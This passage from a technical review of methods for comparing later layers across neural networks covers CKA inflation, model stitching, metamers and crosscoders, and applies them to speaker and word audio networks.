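For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the best score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that this search inflates scores, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than their average. If chance scores have mean μ and typical spread σ, the best of M layer pairs has an expected score of at most about

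μ + C · σ · √(log M)

where C is a constant. Suppose that unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For two networks with 6 layers each, the best of the 36 scores would be about 0.14 if the scores were independent. For two networks with 32 layers each, the best of 1,024 would be about 0.165. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper networks still get an advantage.

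To correct for this, the researchers repeated the whole search on shuffled inputs, using the same shuffle for all of a network's layers. Correcting each pair of layers separately isn't enough, because the search can still select whichever pair matches best by chance.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with image networks from 0.86 to 0.45, and the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared. Both the search and the width of the networks had contributed to the inflation. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that large models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

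Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the shared neighbours reflect only a rough similarity. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same make for a language model.

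They tested this by adding more pictures and captions. For one image network and one language model, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two had in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. The drop remained when they searched for the best-matching layers again at each size and corrected for the search. When they compared the nearest 1% instead of the nearest ten, the share stayed about the same as the number of pairs grew.

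A score of 0.8% is still about 12,000 times what we'd expect by chance with 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared a language model with an audio network, using 100,000 sounds and their descriptions. But larger collections don't lower the score for every pair of networks. Two language models of different sizes agreed on an item's nearest neighbour about 60% of the time in collections of any size up to a million items.

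They also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. It partly continued when they judged models by text prediction, but similarity to the image network levelled off when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead.

In another experiment, Koepke and colleagues gave models ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. CKA between image networks and language models reached 83–92% of the level between two image networks, but RSA reached only 51–58%. They attribute this difference to CKA giving more weight to a few broad directions. They also think the models share rough categories but not finer detail. This view fits less well with their finding that, within single categories, RSA reached 77–85% of the level between image networks, a larger share than across all the photographs.

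### What decides whether later layers match

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of coarseness most directly, by keeping the networks the same and changing only how fine a distinction the measure required. Their result suggests why later layers might match in some comparisons but not in others. For example, two speaker networks might match well on a coarse measure because both separate high voices from low ones, yet order similar voices quite differently. We can't tell from filter pairing whether this happens in Afonja and colleagues' networks.

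There is also good evidence that overlap between tasks matters. In Xie and colleagues' image networks, changing only the target made the last layers differ. The comparison of Gemma with its instruction-trained version also supports this. But neither experiment increased the overlap in steps, so we don't know how much two tasks have to share before their later layers match.

Layers can match across networks even when they are close to the output. Wolfram and Schein's models matched near the output, where they all had to predict text. In Mehrer and colleagues' AlexNet networks, similarity recovered just before the output. Layers near the output probably match better when the networks' outputs are alike. None of these experiments varied a layer's distance from the output while keeping its depth the same, so the effects of distance and depth are hard to separate.

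The effect of broad training is the least certain. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, measured the linear match between image models on held-out pictures. Models that did better on ImageNet matched one another more closely. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* describes a similar earlier result, in which networks that did well on new examples were more alike than networks that had overfitted. These are correlations, and the better models may also have had more similar training data.

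Ogg's audio networks have the same problem. The most broadly trained network was the closest to each specialised one, but it had also trained on the same kinds of sound as both. To isolate the effect of breadth, a researcher would have to widen the training of two networks without giving them more examples or labels in common.

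## What a match or a mismatch shows about what a network computes

Researchers usually compare layers to learn what the layers do. Two networks can rely on different information even when the features at their fourth layers match closely, so a match does not show that the layer does the same job in both. A mismatch does not show that the jobs differ either, because a hidden layer can change a great deal while the network's output stays the same.

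### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a hidden layer has in a very simple case, a linear network with two layers of weights. Its hidden response and output are

**h** = W₁**x** and **y** = W₂**h** = W₂W₁**x**

The output depends only on the product W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ without changing any output. The hidden response changes from **h** to Q**h**, which may be a heavily stretched version of **h**. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ gives it zero weight or cancels it out.

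To show how much a network's hidden responses can vary without changing its output, the researchers used a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that give the right output for every item but make the hidden responses, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities among these responses are unrelated to the hierarchy.

They also let networks drift at random among weights that solve a task perfectly. RSA scores involving one of these unconstrained networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Linear matches were also misleading. A layer full of irrelevant information predicted other layers well, even when the other network computed a different function, because the regression had more information to use. Even when both networks computed the same function, a layer with only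 the information its task needed was bad at predicting a layer full of irrelevant information.

ReLU networks don't allow every choice of Q, but their layers can be changed in other ways without affecting the output. For example, we can add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Suppose a layer has two independent units with variance 1, and we add such a unit, unrelated to the first two, with variance 9. CKA between the old layer and the new one is 2/(1.41 × 9.11), or 0.16, although the two networks always give the same output.

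Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They altered its weights until its hidden responses to 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The label it predicted for each training image did not change.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result can be decrypted to give the corresponding result of the ordinary calculation, but it looks meaningless without the key. Comparing the encrypted intermediate results with the ordinary ones would probably show no match, even though the underlying calculation is the same. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so we have little reason to expect a trained network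 to work this way.

### Noise in the weights

Ordinary training may never produce a hidden layer shaped like an elephant, so Braun and colleagues asked what would favour layers that reflect the task.

A network's performance on new or noisy inputs depends only on the product W₂W₁, so that performance can't distinguish between two networks that split the same product differently.

Noise in the weights does distinguish between them. Take a network with one hidden unit that has to reproduce its input, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Any incoming weight a and outgoing weight b will do if ab = 1. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight, the expected squared error is

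σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

| Incoming weight (a) | Outgoing weight (b) | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 |

Without noise, all three networks are perfect. With noise, the third does about 50 times worse than the first, because its large outgoing weight magnifies any error in the incoming weight. Shrinking a unit to a tenth of its size, which lowered CKA to 0.71 in an earlier example, therefore makes a network more sensitive to noise, even though its output without noise is unchanged.

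For two-layer linear networks in general, Braun and colleagues prove that the expected error under suitably scaled weight noise grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H is the table of hidden responses. Irrelevant information makes ‖H‖ larger without improving the output, so the solutions with the lowest expected error leave it out. These solutions all have the same pattern of similarities among the hidden responses to the training inputs. If no training input is a weighted sum of the others, this pattern depends only on the target outputs. In the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy get similar hidden responses.

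This gives a possible reason for the third premise of the argument from task specificity, that training weakens distinctions the labels don't need. Two such networks trained on the same data would have a CKA of 1, while networks trained on different labels would generally have different geometries. In either case, their units might still fail to match, because the hidden layer is free to rotate.

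It is less clear whether real training exerts this pressure. Braun and colleagues suggest that penalties on large weights could have a similar effect, and that training may favour small weights even without a penalty. But they describe this as a bias of some training methods, not a general principle. Their proofs also cover only two-layer linear networks.

They did find a similar effect in ReLU networks trained on MNIST. They rescaled units, added useless ones or duplicated existing ones without changing the output. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplication did less harm than the other changes, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

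### Lowering CKA without losing accuracy

Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA can fall a long way in a trained image network while its accuracy barely changes. They cut the network at one layer and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that initially passed every activation through unchanged. They then trained the linear layer to keep the classifications correct while minimizing CKA between its input and output. CKA fell below 0.7, whereas it averaged 0.92 at the join when they stitched separately trained ResNets together in the usual way.

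The researchers had to search for this low score, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. It does show that two networks with a CKA of 0.7 between them can perform equally well on the same task.

CKA can also stay high when behaviour changes. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of networks that learned several tasks one after another, where CKA remained constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two benchmark studies in which geometric and CCA-based measures often failed. Such measures can miss changes that greatly affect accuracy and react strongly to changes that don't affect it.

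### Simple features dominate the scores

Lampinen and colleagues describe a network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. A weighted sum of the list's entries was enough to answer the first question, but the second needed a highly non-linear calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists.

In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, although the network had to report both and they mattered equally to its output. Single units showed the same bias. More of them carried information about the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one.

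Suppose a layer contains just these two features, the easy one with a variance of 50 and the hard one with a variance of 5, and two networks share only one of them and are otherwise unrelated. CKA is 0.99 if they share the easy feature, much as in the earlier example with the replaced weak unit, but only 5²/(50² + 5²), or 0.01, if they share the hard one.

One cause of the bias is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first end up with more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. The other cause is that a large layer can mix several ways of computing a hard feature, such as the two solutions to XOR, which spreads the feature's variance over many directions.

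The bias also affects comparisons with a same-task baseline. Networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained on several easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks. Two networks trained on different tasks can therefore be more similar than two trained on the same task, because both have the same strong, simple features.

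A different measure may not help much. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases with cosine similarity, and they expect soft matching to be vulnerable because it relies on correlations between units. Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, doesn't solve the problem either, because all but two of the last hidden layer's directions in the network with two answers have no effect on the output.

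These experiments used artificial inputs, so it was possible to know every feature the network needed. Nobody has a complete list of such features for a speech network, so an important but weak one would be easy to miss.

### Stitching networks that use different information

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's responses. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks capture the same information.

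One experiment used images of digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify images by the shape of the digit, with background colours chosen at random. Another learned to classify by background colour, with the digits chosen at random. Both networks could classify a third set of images, in which each digit always appeared on its own background colour.

The researchers then joined the early part of the colour network to the later part of the shape network, and trained the connecting layer on the third set of images. The joined network was more accurate than the shape network by itself, no matter where they joined the two.

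The colour network might still have passed on information about shape, even though its task didn't require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour and joined it to a network trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer only on the colour patches. Although these images contained no digits, the joined network was 100% accurate at every cut, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The connecting layer had evidently learned to convert the response to each colour into one that the later layers would classify as a particular digit.

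They got similar results with more realistic networks. In one experiment, they joined an ImageNet network to a network that recognises birdsong from spectrograms, and paired ten classes of photograph with ten species of bird. In another, they replaced the early part of a network with random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class, and fed the noise into an ImageNet network. The table shows the accuracy of the joined networks.

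| Position of the cut | Photographs into birdsong network | Clustered noise into ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Before block 2 | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| Before block 3 | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| Before block 4 | 46.2% | 100% |
| Before block 5 | 75.6% | 100% |
| Before the output layer | 88.4% | 100% |
| Receiving network on its own task | 78.0% | 76.1% |

Here the later layers stitch together best, even though photographs and birdsong have almost nothing in common. Smith and colleagues think this is because the responses form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise to the clusters in their digit experiment, the joined network became less accurate.

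Neural collapse would make stitching especially easy near the output, because a linear map plus a constant can move the collapsed classes to any other set of points, and so can pair the two networks' classes in any order. Smith and colleagues did something similar by joining a digit network to itself so that it classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. This worked best in the later layers.

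Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments with colour patches, birdsong and noise depart from the usual test, because the connecting layer was trained on a task the receiving network never learned. The first experiment is closer to normal practice, but leaked information about shape could explain its result. Together, the experiments suggest that a successful stitch is good evidence that the first network separates the classes, but weak evidence about which features it uses to do so.

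Some stitches do fail. Standard ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, whereas training on stylised pictures with misleading textures forces a network to use shape. The early part of a standard network worked well with the later part of a stylised one, reaching 74% accuracy compared with the stylised network's 60%. Joining the early part of the stylised network to the later part of the standard one gave at most 49%, compared with the standard network's 76%. The stylised network performs poorly even on stylised pictures, which may explain the failure better than any difference in features.

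*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that these misleading successes occur because standard stitching doesn't account for each network's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the network's response the same. Changing the digit has little effect on the colour network's response, and changing the colour has little effect on the shape network's. This difference doesn't show up in images where colour and digit always agree.

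### Metamers

Researchers can find a network's invariances by constructing metamers, which are inputs that differ from a natural input but produce nearly the same response at a chosen layer. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for image and audio networks and tested whether people and other networks could recognise them, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

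Feather and colleagues made each metamer of a recording with the same kind of search as activation maximisation. The search starts from white noise and adjusts the sound until the whole chosen layer responds as it did to the recording. All the later layers then respond the same way too, because they receive the same activations, so the network gives the metamer and the recording the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if its response was much closer to the recording's than the responses to two random natural inputs are to each other.

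The audio networks had learned a 793-word task like the one Stephenson and colleagues' word network learned. Metamers from their early layers closely resembled the original recordings, but those from late layers sounded like noise, and people were much worse at recognising the words in them. The same happened with ten standard image networks. People's accuracy fell almost to chance for the last layers, although the networks classified the metamers as reliably as natural pictures.

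Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were mostly the ones that other networks got wrong. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has invariances of its own, beyond those its task requires. Metamers from the standard audio network transferred to other networks better than those from the image network. The researchers suggest this is because all the audio networks start with the same fixed model of the inner ear.

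A comparison based on natural recordings can miss such differences. Suppose two acoustic cues to a word always agree in the probe recordings. One network has a layer with a single unit that detects the first cue, and the other has a layer with a single unit that detects the second. CKA between the two layers is 1. But a metamer for the first network needs to preserve only the first cue, so the second network may not recognise it.

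Feather and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how well an audio network predicted responses across the auditory cortex and how recognisable its metamers were.

Metamers from late layers are very unlike speech, so the differences they reveal may rarely affect how a network handles real recordings. These differences can also be reduced, since adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes designed to mislead it, made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise. Recognisable metamers would be weak evidence by themselves that a network processes speech as people do, because a network that copied its input would produce them too.

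### Similarity relative to a stated task

Two layers can share some information and differ in the rest, so asking whether they are similar in general may not have a useful answer. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity relative to a particular task instead. Two layers Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar with respect to the labels Y if

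I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

The first term measures how much information about the labels Z₂ adds to Z₁, and the second measures how much Z₁ adds to Z₂. If both are zero, neither layer has information about the labels that the other lacks.

If two layers are similar on a fine task, they are also similar on any coarser task whose labels follow from the fine ones. For example, two layers that are similar with respect to which of 1,251 people is speaking must also be similar with respect to whether the speaker is a child or an adult. The speaker's identity determines their age group, so if Z₂ adds nothing about identity, it can't add anything about age group.

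The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because two layers could separate children from adults equally well and still differ in what they reveal about individual speakers. It also doesn't extend to unrelated labels. The speaker's identity doesn't determine the word being spoken, so two layers that are similar for speakers may be very different for words.

The most fine-grained task is to reconstruct the input itself. Layers that are similar for this task are similar for every task whose labels the input determines. This requirement is much stronger than the one two speaker-identification networks need to meet.

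A network's later layers can't necessarily extract all the information in an earlier layer, so Almudévar and Ortega also define a version of their measure limited to a chosen type of calculation, such as a linear map. They estimate it by stitching in both directions, dividing each joined network's accuracy by the receiving network's accuracy, and taking the lower ratio. In 12,459 comparisons between the layers of 58 image networks, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

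To test the guarantee, they used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and the 20 groups that contain them. They kept the networks' hidden layers the same and changed only the labels. Similarity was consistently higher for the 20 groups than for the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions among the highest scores, which they attribute to noise in training. The proof covers only perfect similarity. All the networks were supervised image classifiers, so we don't know how well the measure works for speech.

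The result fits Koepke and colleagues' evidence that large networks agree more on rough categories than on fine detail. But the difficulty with coloured digits remains. If every digit has its own colour, a layer that contains only colour and a layer that contains only shape carry the same information about the label, so they are similar under the definition. If the colours are then made random, the colour layer carries no information about the digit. A claim that two layers are similar therefore has to specify the inputs as well as the labels.

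### The unmatched fourth layers

The two speaker networks of Afonja and colleagues compute different functions, since they output scores for different people. We already know this from their labels, so the missing filter pairs in layer 4 add no information about it. The missing pairs also don't show that the fourth layers play different roles in computing those scores, which would be more informative.

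The two layers could still divide the same information differently among their filters, because even the solutions most robust to weight noise in Braun and colleagues' linear networks allow the hidden layer to be rotated.

Metamers are another reason to doubt comparisons of filters by their preferred sounds. The late layers of Feather and colleagues' audio networks responded to these noise-like sounds almost exactly as they did to speech. A fourth-layer filter's preferred sound may likewise have many features that are specific to one network.

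The pairs in the first three layers are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. If third-layer filters are like the units that Lampinen and colleagues describe, two of them could pair because both respond strongly to the same frequency band, even though their weaker responses to how a sound changes over time differ. So the third layers may differ more than the pairs suggest, and the fourth layers may differ less.

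Because of the missing pairs, an attacker who wants to copy the LibriSpeech network couldn't rely on filter pairing to replace its fourth-layer filters one by one with filters from the VoxCeleb network. The method doesn't reliably show which filter should replace which.

We would have to specify the labels and the recordings to say that the fourth layers differ in what they compute. The layers might be equally informative about whether a LibriSpeech reader has a high or a low voice, but not about which of the 1,251 readers is speaking. A successful stitch on the readers' identities would be more convincing than the one between colours and digits, because a linear connecting layer can move ten clusters to arbitrary positions, but not 1,251 when each layer has at most 512 units. The stitch still wouldn't show whether both networks recognise people by their voices or by the sound of their microphones.

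## How to compare later layers so that the result can be interpreted

Two layers can contain the same information but arrange it differently and feed it into different outputs, so no single score can show whether they match. A researcher has to choose a question first, because each question requires a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Do the networks have the same individual features? | Unit match | The features are missing, or spread over several units |
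| Can a weighted sum recover one layer from the other? | Linear match, in both directions | The information is missing, buried in noise or tangled |
| Do both layers treat the same inputs as alike? | Geometric match | The layers emphasise different things or contain different information |
| Can one network use the other's layer for certain labels? | Stitching, in both directions | No simple connecting layer works, or training didn't find one |
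| Would the features help train a network for the other task? | Frozen layers, with a same-task control | The features suit the other task less well |

An attacker who wants to reuse parts of one speaker network in another should ask one of the last two questions. Someone who wants to know whether both networks contain information about pitch should start with the linear match, because a pitch feature in one network may have no single counterpart in the other.

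### Reference scores and layer pairs

To interpret a cross-task score, we need two reference scores from the same layer, one for same-task pairs and one for pairs of untrained networks. If untrained pairs score 0.30, same-task pairs 0.70 and cross-task pairs 0.50, the cross-task score is halfway between the two references. If untrained pairs also scored 0.50, the architecture alone could explain the cross-task score. Training can also make networks less alike than untrained ones, as it did for Hermann and Lampinen's texture networks. Reporting all three scores is therefore safer than reporting only how far the cross-task score lies between the references, as a fraction.

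Two networks could share more than the same-task score measures. Lampinen and colleagues discuss how neuroscientists often treat similarity between individuals as a "noise ceiling", the best score a model could be expected to reach. But two networks may compute the same feature in forms that don't predict each other, so some of what looks like noise may matter to the task. A cross-task pair that reaches the same-task level may share only the features that are easy to match.

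The researcher should also choose which layers to compare before seeing any scores, because searching for the best match inflates the result. Khaous and Wisniewski compared pre-trained speech models with fixed calculations of a sound's frequencies. They estimated that 46% of the models' apparent advantage came from choosing the best of each model's many layers, when the fixed calculations offered only one option.

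When two networks have the same design, researchers should compare layers at the same position, such as layer 4 with layer 4. When the designs differ, it is reasonable to compare layers at the same relative depth, although one design may compute a feature earlier than the other. Researchers can also show the scores for every pair of layers, as long as the main result uses pairs chosen in advance.

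### Probe inputs for both tasks

A comparison of speaker and word networks should use probe recordings in which every speaker says every word, so that speaker and word vary independently. The recordings also need to vary in ways that matter to both tasks. If many people say the same word, a word network has no different words to distinguish, and its responses will vary mainly with whatever speaker information it has kept.

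Cues that usually occur together should vary independently in the probe set. For example, recording everyone on the same two microphones would distinguish a layer that detects voices from one that detects microphones.

### Vowels as a test of the probe set

Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice of inputs can change a comparison. They chose vowels as inputs because the correct arrangement of vowels is known independently of any network. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, vary with how high and how far back the tongue is. Plotting one formant against the other gives each vowel a position on a chart, and the distances between these positions serve as the reference.

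The researchers used read speech in 15 languages, which had from 5 vowel categories (Spanish) to 28 (English). For each of 27 representations, they averaged the responses over the length of each vowel, then over all examples of that vowel. They then used RSA, with a rank correlation, to compare the distances between these averages with the distances between vowels on the chart. The table gives the median score over the 15 languages.

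| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| The vowel chart compared with itself | 1.00 |
| Eight pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Three fixed spectral calculations | 0.85 |
| Four networks that compress audio | 0.84 |
| Raw measurements of four formants | 0.76 |
| Nine untrained networks | 0.50 |
| An image network given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 0.33 |

The untrained networks are the bottom of the scale and the chart itself is the top. The pre-trained models score 0.047 higher than the spectral calculations, which is 9.4% of the distance from bottom to top.

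To test how much the choice of vowels affects the result, the researchers used English because it had the most vowel categories. They drew 500 random sets of five vowels and measured how far a speech model called HuBERT outscored one of the spectral calculations. HuBERT's advantage averaged 0.0545, but it differed by an average of 0.146 between two sets. If the advantages followed a bell curve, the spectral calculation would score higher on about a third of the sets.

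The number of vowels made almost no difference to the average advantage, which was 0.055 with five vowels and 0.059 with all 28. But the advantage varied less across larger sets, and its standard deviation fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with 20. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 vowels share at least 12. The figure of 0.146 therefore describes small sets, and this variation is less of a concern for a researcher with many conditions.

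Unrealistic vowel sets explain only a little of the variation. When the researchers kept only sets about as spread out as the vowel systems of the 15 languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell by 22%.

The results also depended on how fine the categories were. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 groups raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224. Coarse categories can therefore hide differences between representations, as they did in Koepke and colleagues' comparisons of image and language models.

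Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the spectral calculation beat the speech model, changing the minimum vowel duration reduced the calculation's lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had hoped to predict such effects by checking which vowels the cutoff removed, but couldn't. The only reliable test was to repeat the comparison with different cutoffs.

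Most rankings of the models stayed similar after these changes. With random sets of 14 vowels, the rankings of all 27 representations correlated at 0.93 on average, or 0.84 without the untrained networks and the image network. With five vowels, the correlation fell to 0.54 for all the representations and 0.31 without those networks. The rankings of languages were much less stable, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.79 when the researchers changed the cutoff or the type of distance. They conclude that they can rely on their comparisons between models but not on those between languages.

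The study compares each representation with a vowel chart rather than comparing two later layers, and its results on the choice of vowels come from one language. But the grouping problem applies directly to speaker and word networks. Averaging each speaker's recordings removes most of the differences between words from both tables, and averaging by word removes most of the differences between speakers. Comparing individual recordings avoids this, and leaves only the choice of which recordings to include.

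Comparisons that involve untrained networks also need precise arithmetic, because these networks' responses to different vowels can be so similar that rounding errors change the order of the smallest distances. When Khaous and Wisniewski switched to more precise arithmetic, one score rose from 0.794 to 0.891, although the scores they reported changed by at most 0.0066.

### One dictionary for two networks

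Comparing the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a middle option between matching single units and matching whole layers. The SAE learns a long list of features, called a dictionary, and represents each of the layer's responses as a sum of a few of them. Each feature is a pattern across all the layer's units, so it doesn't have to correspond to one unit.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two networks. Leaving out constants, it approximates their responses to the same input as

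**h**(A) ≈ Σ z(j)·**a**(j) and **h**(B) ≈ Σ z(j)·**b**(j), with j running over the features

Here z(j) is the strength of feature j, which is the same for both networks, and **a**(j) and **b**(j) are its patterns in A and B. A common measure of how exclusive the feature is to A is

‖**a**(j)‖ / ( ‖**a**(j)‖ + ‖**b**(j)‖ )

A value of 0.5 means the pattern is equally long in both networks, and 1 means it has no length in B.

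*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on the final layers of three image networks trained on different tasks. One was trained to classify photographs, one to match images with text, and the third, DINOv2, was trained without labels. The shared dictionary had 6,144 features, and over 1,000 of them responded about equally often in all three networks. For roughly the 100 most important features, when one network's version responded to part of an image, the other two also responded 50–80% of the time. Some features responded only in DINOv2, including several for converging perspective lines.

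So the final layers of networks trained on different tasks can share many features, but the proportion is hard to estimate because training the shared dictionary favours features that help reconstruct all three networks. Only 23–38% of its features had a reasonably close counterpart in a dictionary trained on one network alone.

### When an exclusive feature isn't exclusive

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction, by classifying shared features as exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared a small Gemma language model with a version trained for conversation. The first crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's strength and the length of its patterns. It classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the original.

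One cause is shrinkage. Consider a single feature with strength 1, whose true pattern in network B has length c. If training chooses a length d that minimises

(c − d)² + λd

the best choice is c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a pattern of length 1 shrinks to 0.8, but a pattern of length 0.1 disappears. The crosscoder then treats the feature as exclusive to A, although B has a weak version of it. This could easily happen with a word network that weakens speaker information without removing it.

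The other cause is that the crosscoder may describe the same feature with one dictionary entry in A and different entries in B. To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly exclusive feature and found the multiple of it that best explained the other network's responses. They then divided this by the corresponding multiple for the first network. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. They also removed most of the errors by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs.

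Networks with different architectures are harder to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each network so that training wouldn't favour shared features. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the features exclusive to one network but usually also produced more false ones. When they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend the method for finding candidates to test and stress that an exclusive feature doesn't show that the other network lacks the concept.

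Features may not divide cleanly into shared and exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each input. The features didn't form clear groups, and some classified as shared had patterns pointing in opposite directions. If the two networks were trained separately, the direction may mean little, because their units have no common order or sign. Still, the result shows that similar pattern lengths aren't enough to establish that a feature plays the same role in both networks.

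### How dictionaries vary between training runs

A dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has random initial weights of its own, so two dictionaries can differ even if they describe the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its patterns for reading from and writing to the layer both had a close match in the other SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in another run.

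| Study | Network | Features in the dictionary | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | about 16,000 | 75% on average |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the writing pattern to match. Dictionary size probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs with larger dictionaries. Training more SAEs increased the share of features with a match only slowly, and with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

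The features that recur across runs seem to be the important ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of features and measured how well GPT-2 could still predict text. Removing stable features hurt its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features weren't pure noise, though, because together they covered much the same directions in each run, even though individual ones rarely reappeared. Different runs seem to divide the same region into features differently, much as two networks can divide the same information differently among their units.

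Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable between runs than those that keep a fixed number of features. But the L1 penalty produced most of the false exclusive features in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, which makes it difficult to choose a method for comparing networks. Repeating a BatchTopK crosscoder several times and counting only the features that recur would reduce both the instability and the number of false exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with three runs. A broad Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in all three, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

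### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

A feature may be present in a layer without affecting the output. Researchers can test for an effect by strengthening, weakening or removing the feature while the network runs and recording what changes. When Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened the Communist Party feature in Qwen, the model's answers moved towards the party's positions, and when they weakened the feature, the answers moved away. The same changes had almost no effect in Llama.

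To make the same change in both networks, they trained a linear map from one network's responses to the other's and used it to translate the feature's pattern. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. This check doesn't depend on the crosscoder, but it does depend on the map, so a feature could appear exclusive to one network because the map translated it badly.

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between two networks a set of features explains. They took the original Gemma model's responses, added the chat model's exclusive features, and fed the result into the later layers of the chat model:

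**h** = **h**(original) + Σ z(j)·**b**(j), with j running over the chosen features

Here **b**(j) is a feature's pattern in the chat model. They then measured the distance between the resulting predictions and the chat model's usual ones. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the more exclusive half of the chosen features reduced this distance by 50% near the start of a response, while adding the less exclusive half reduced it by only 6%. So the measure of exclusivity was useful for finding features that affected the chat model's behaviour.

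But over whole responses, the information that the crosscoder failed to capture mattered at least as much as the information it captured. A joint dictionary can therefore miss a large part of the difference between two networks. The direct addition also works only because the chat model began as a copy of the original, so their units still largely correspond. For separately trained speaker and word networks, a researcher would first have to fit a map between the layers.

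### Studying one network on its own

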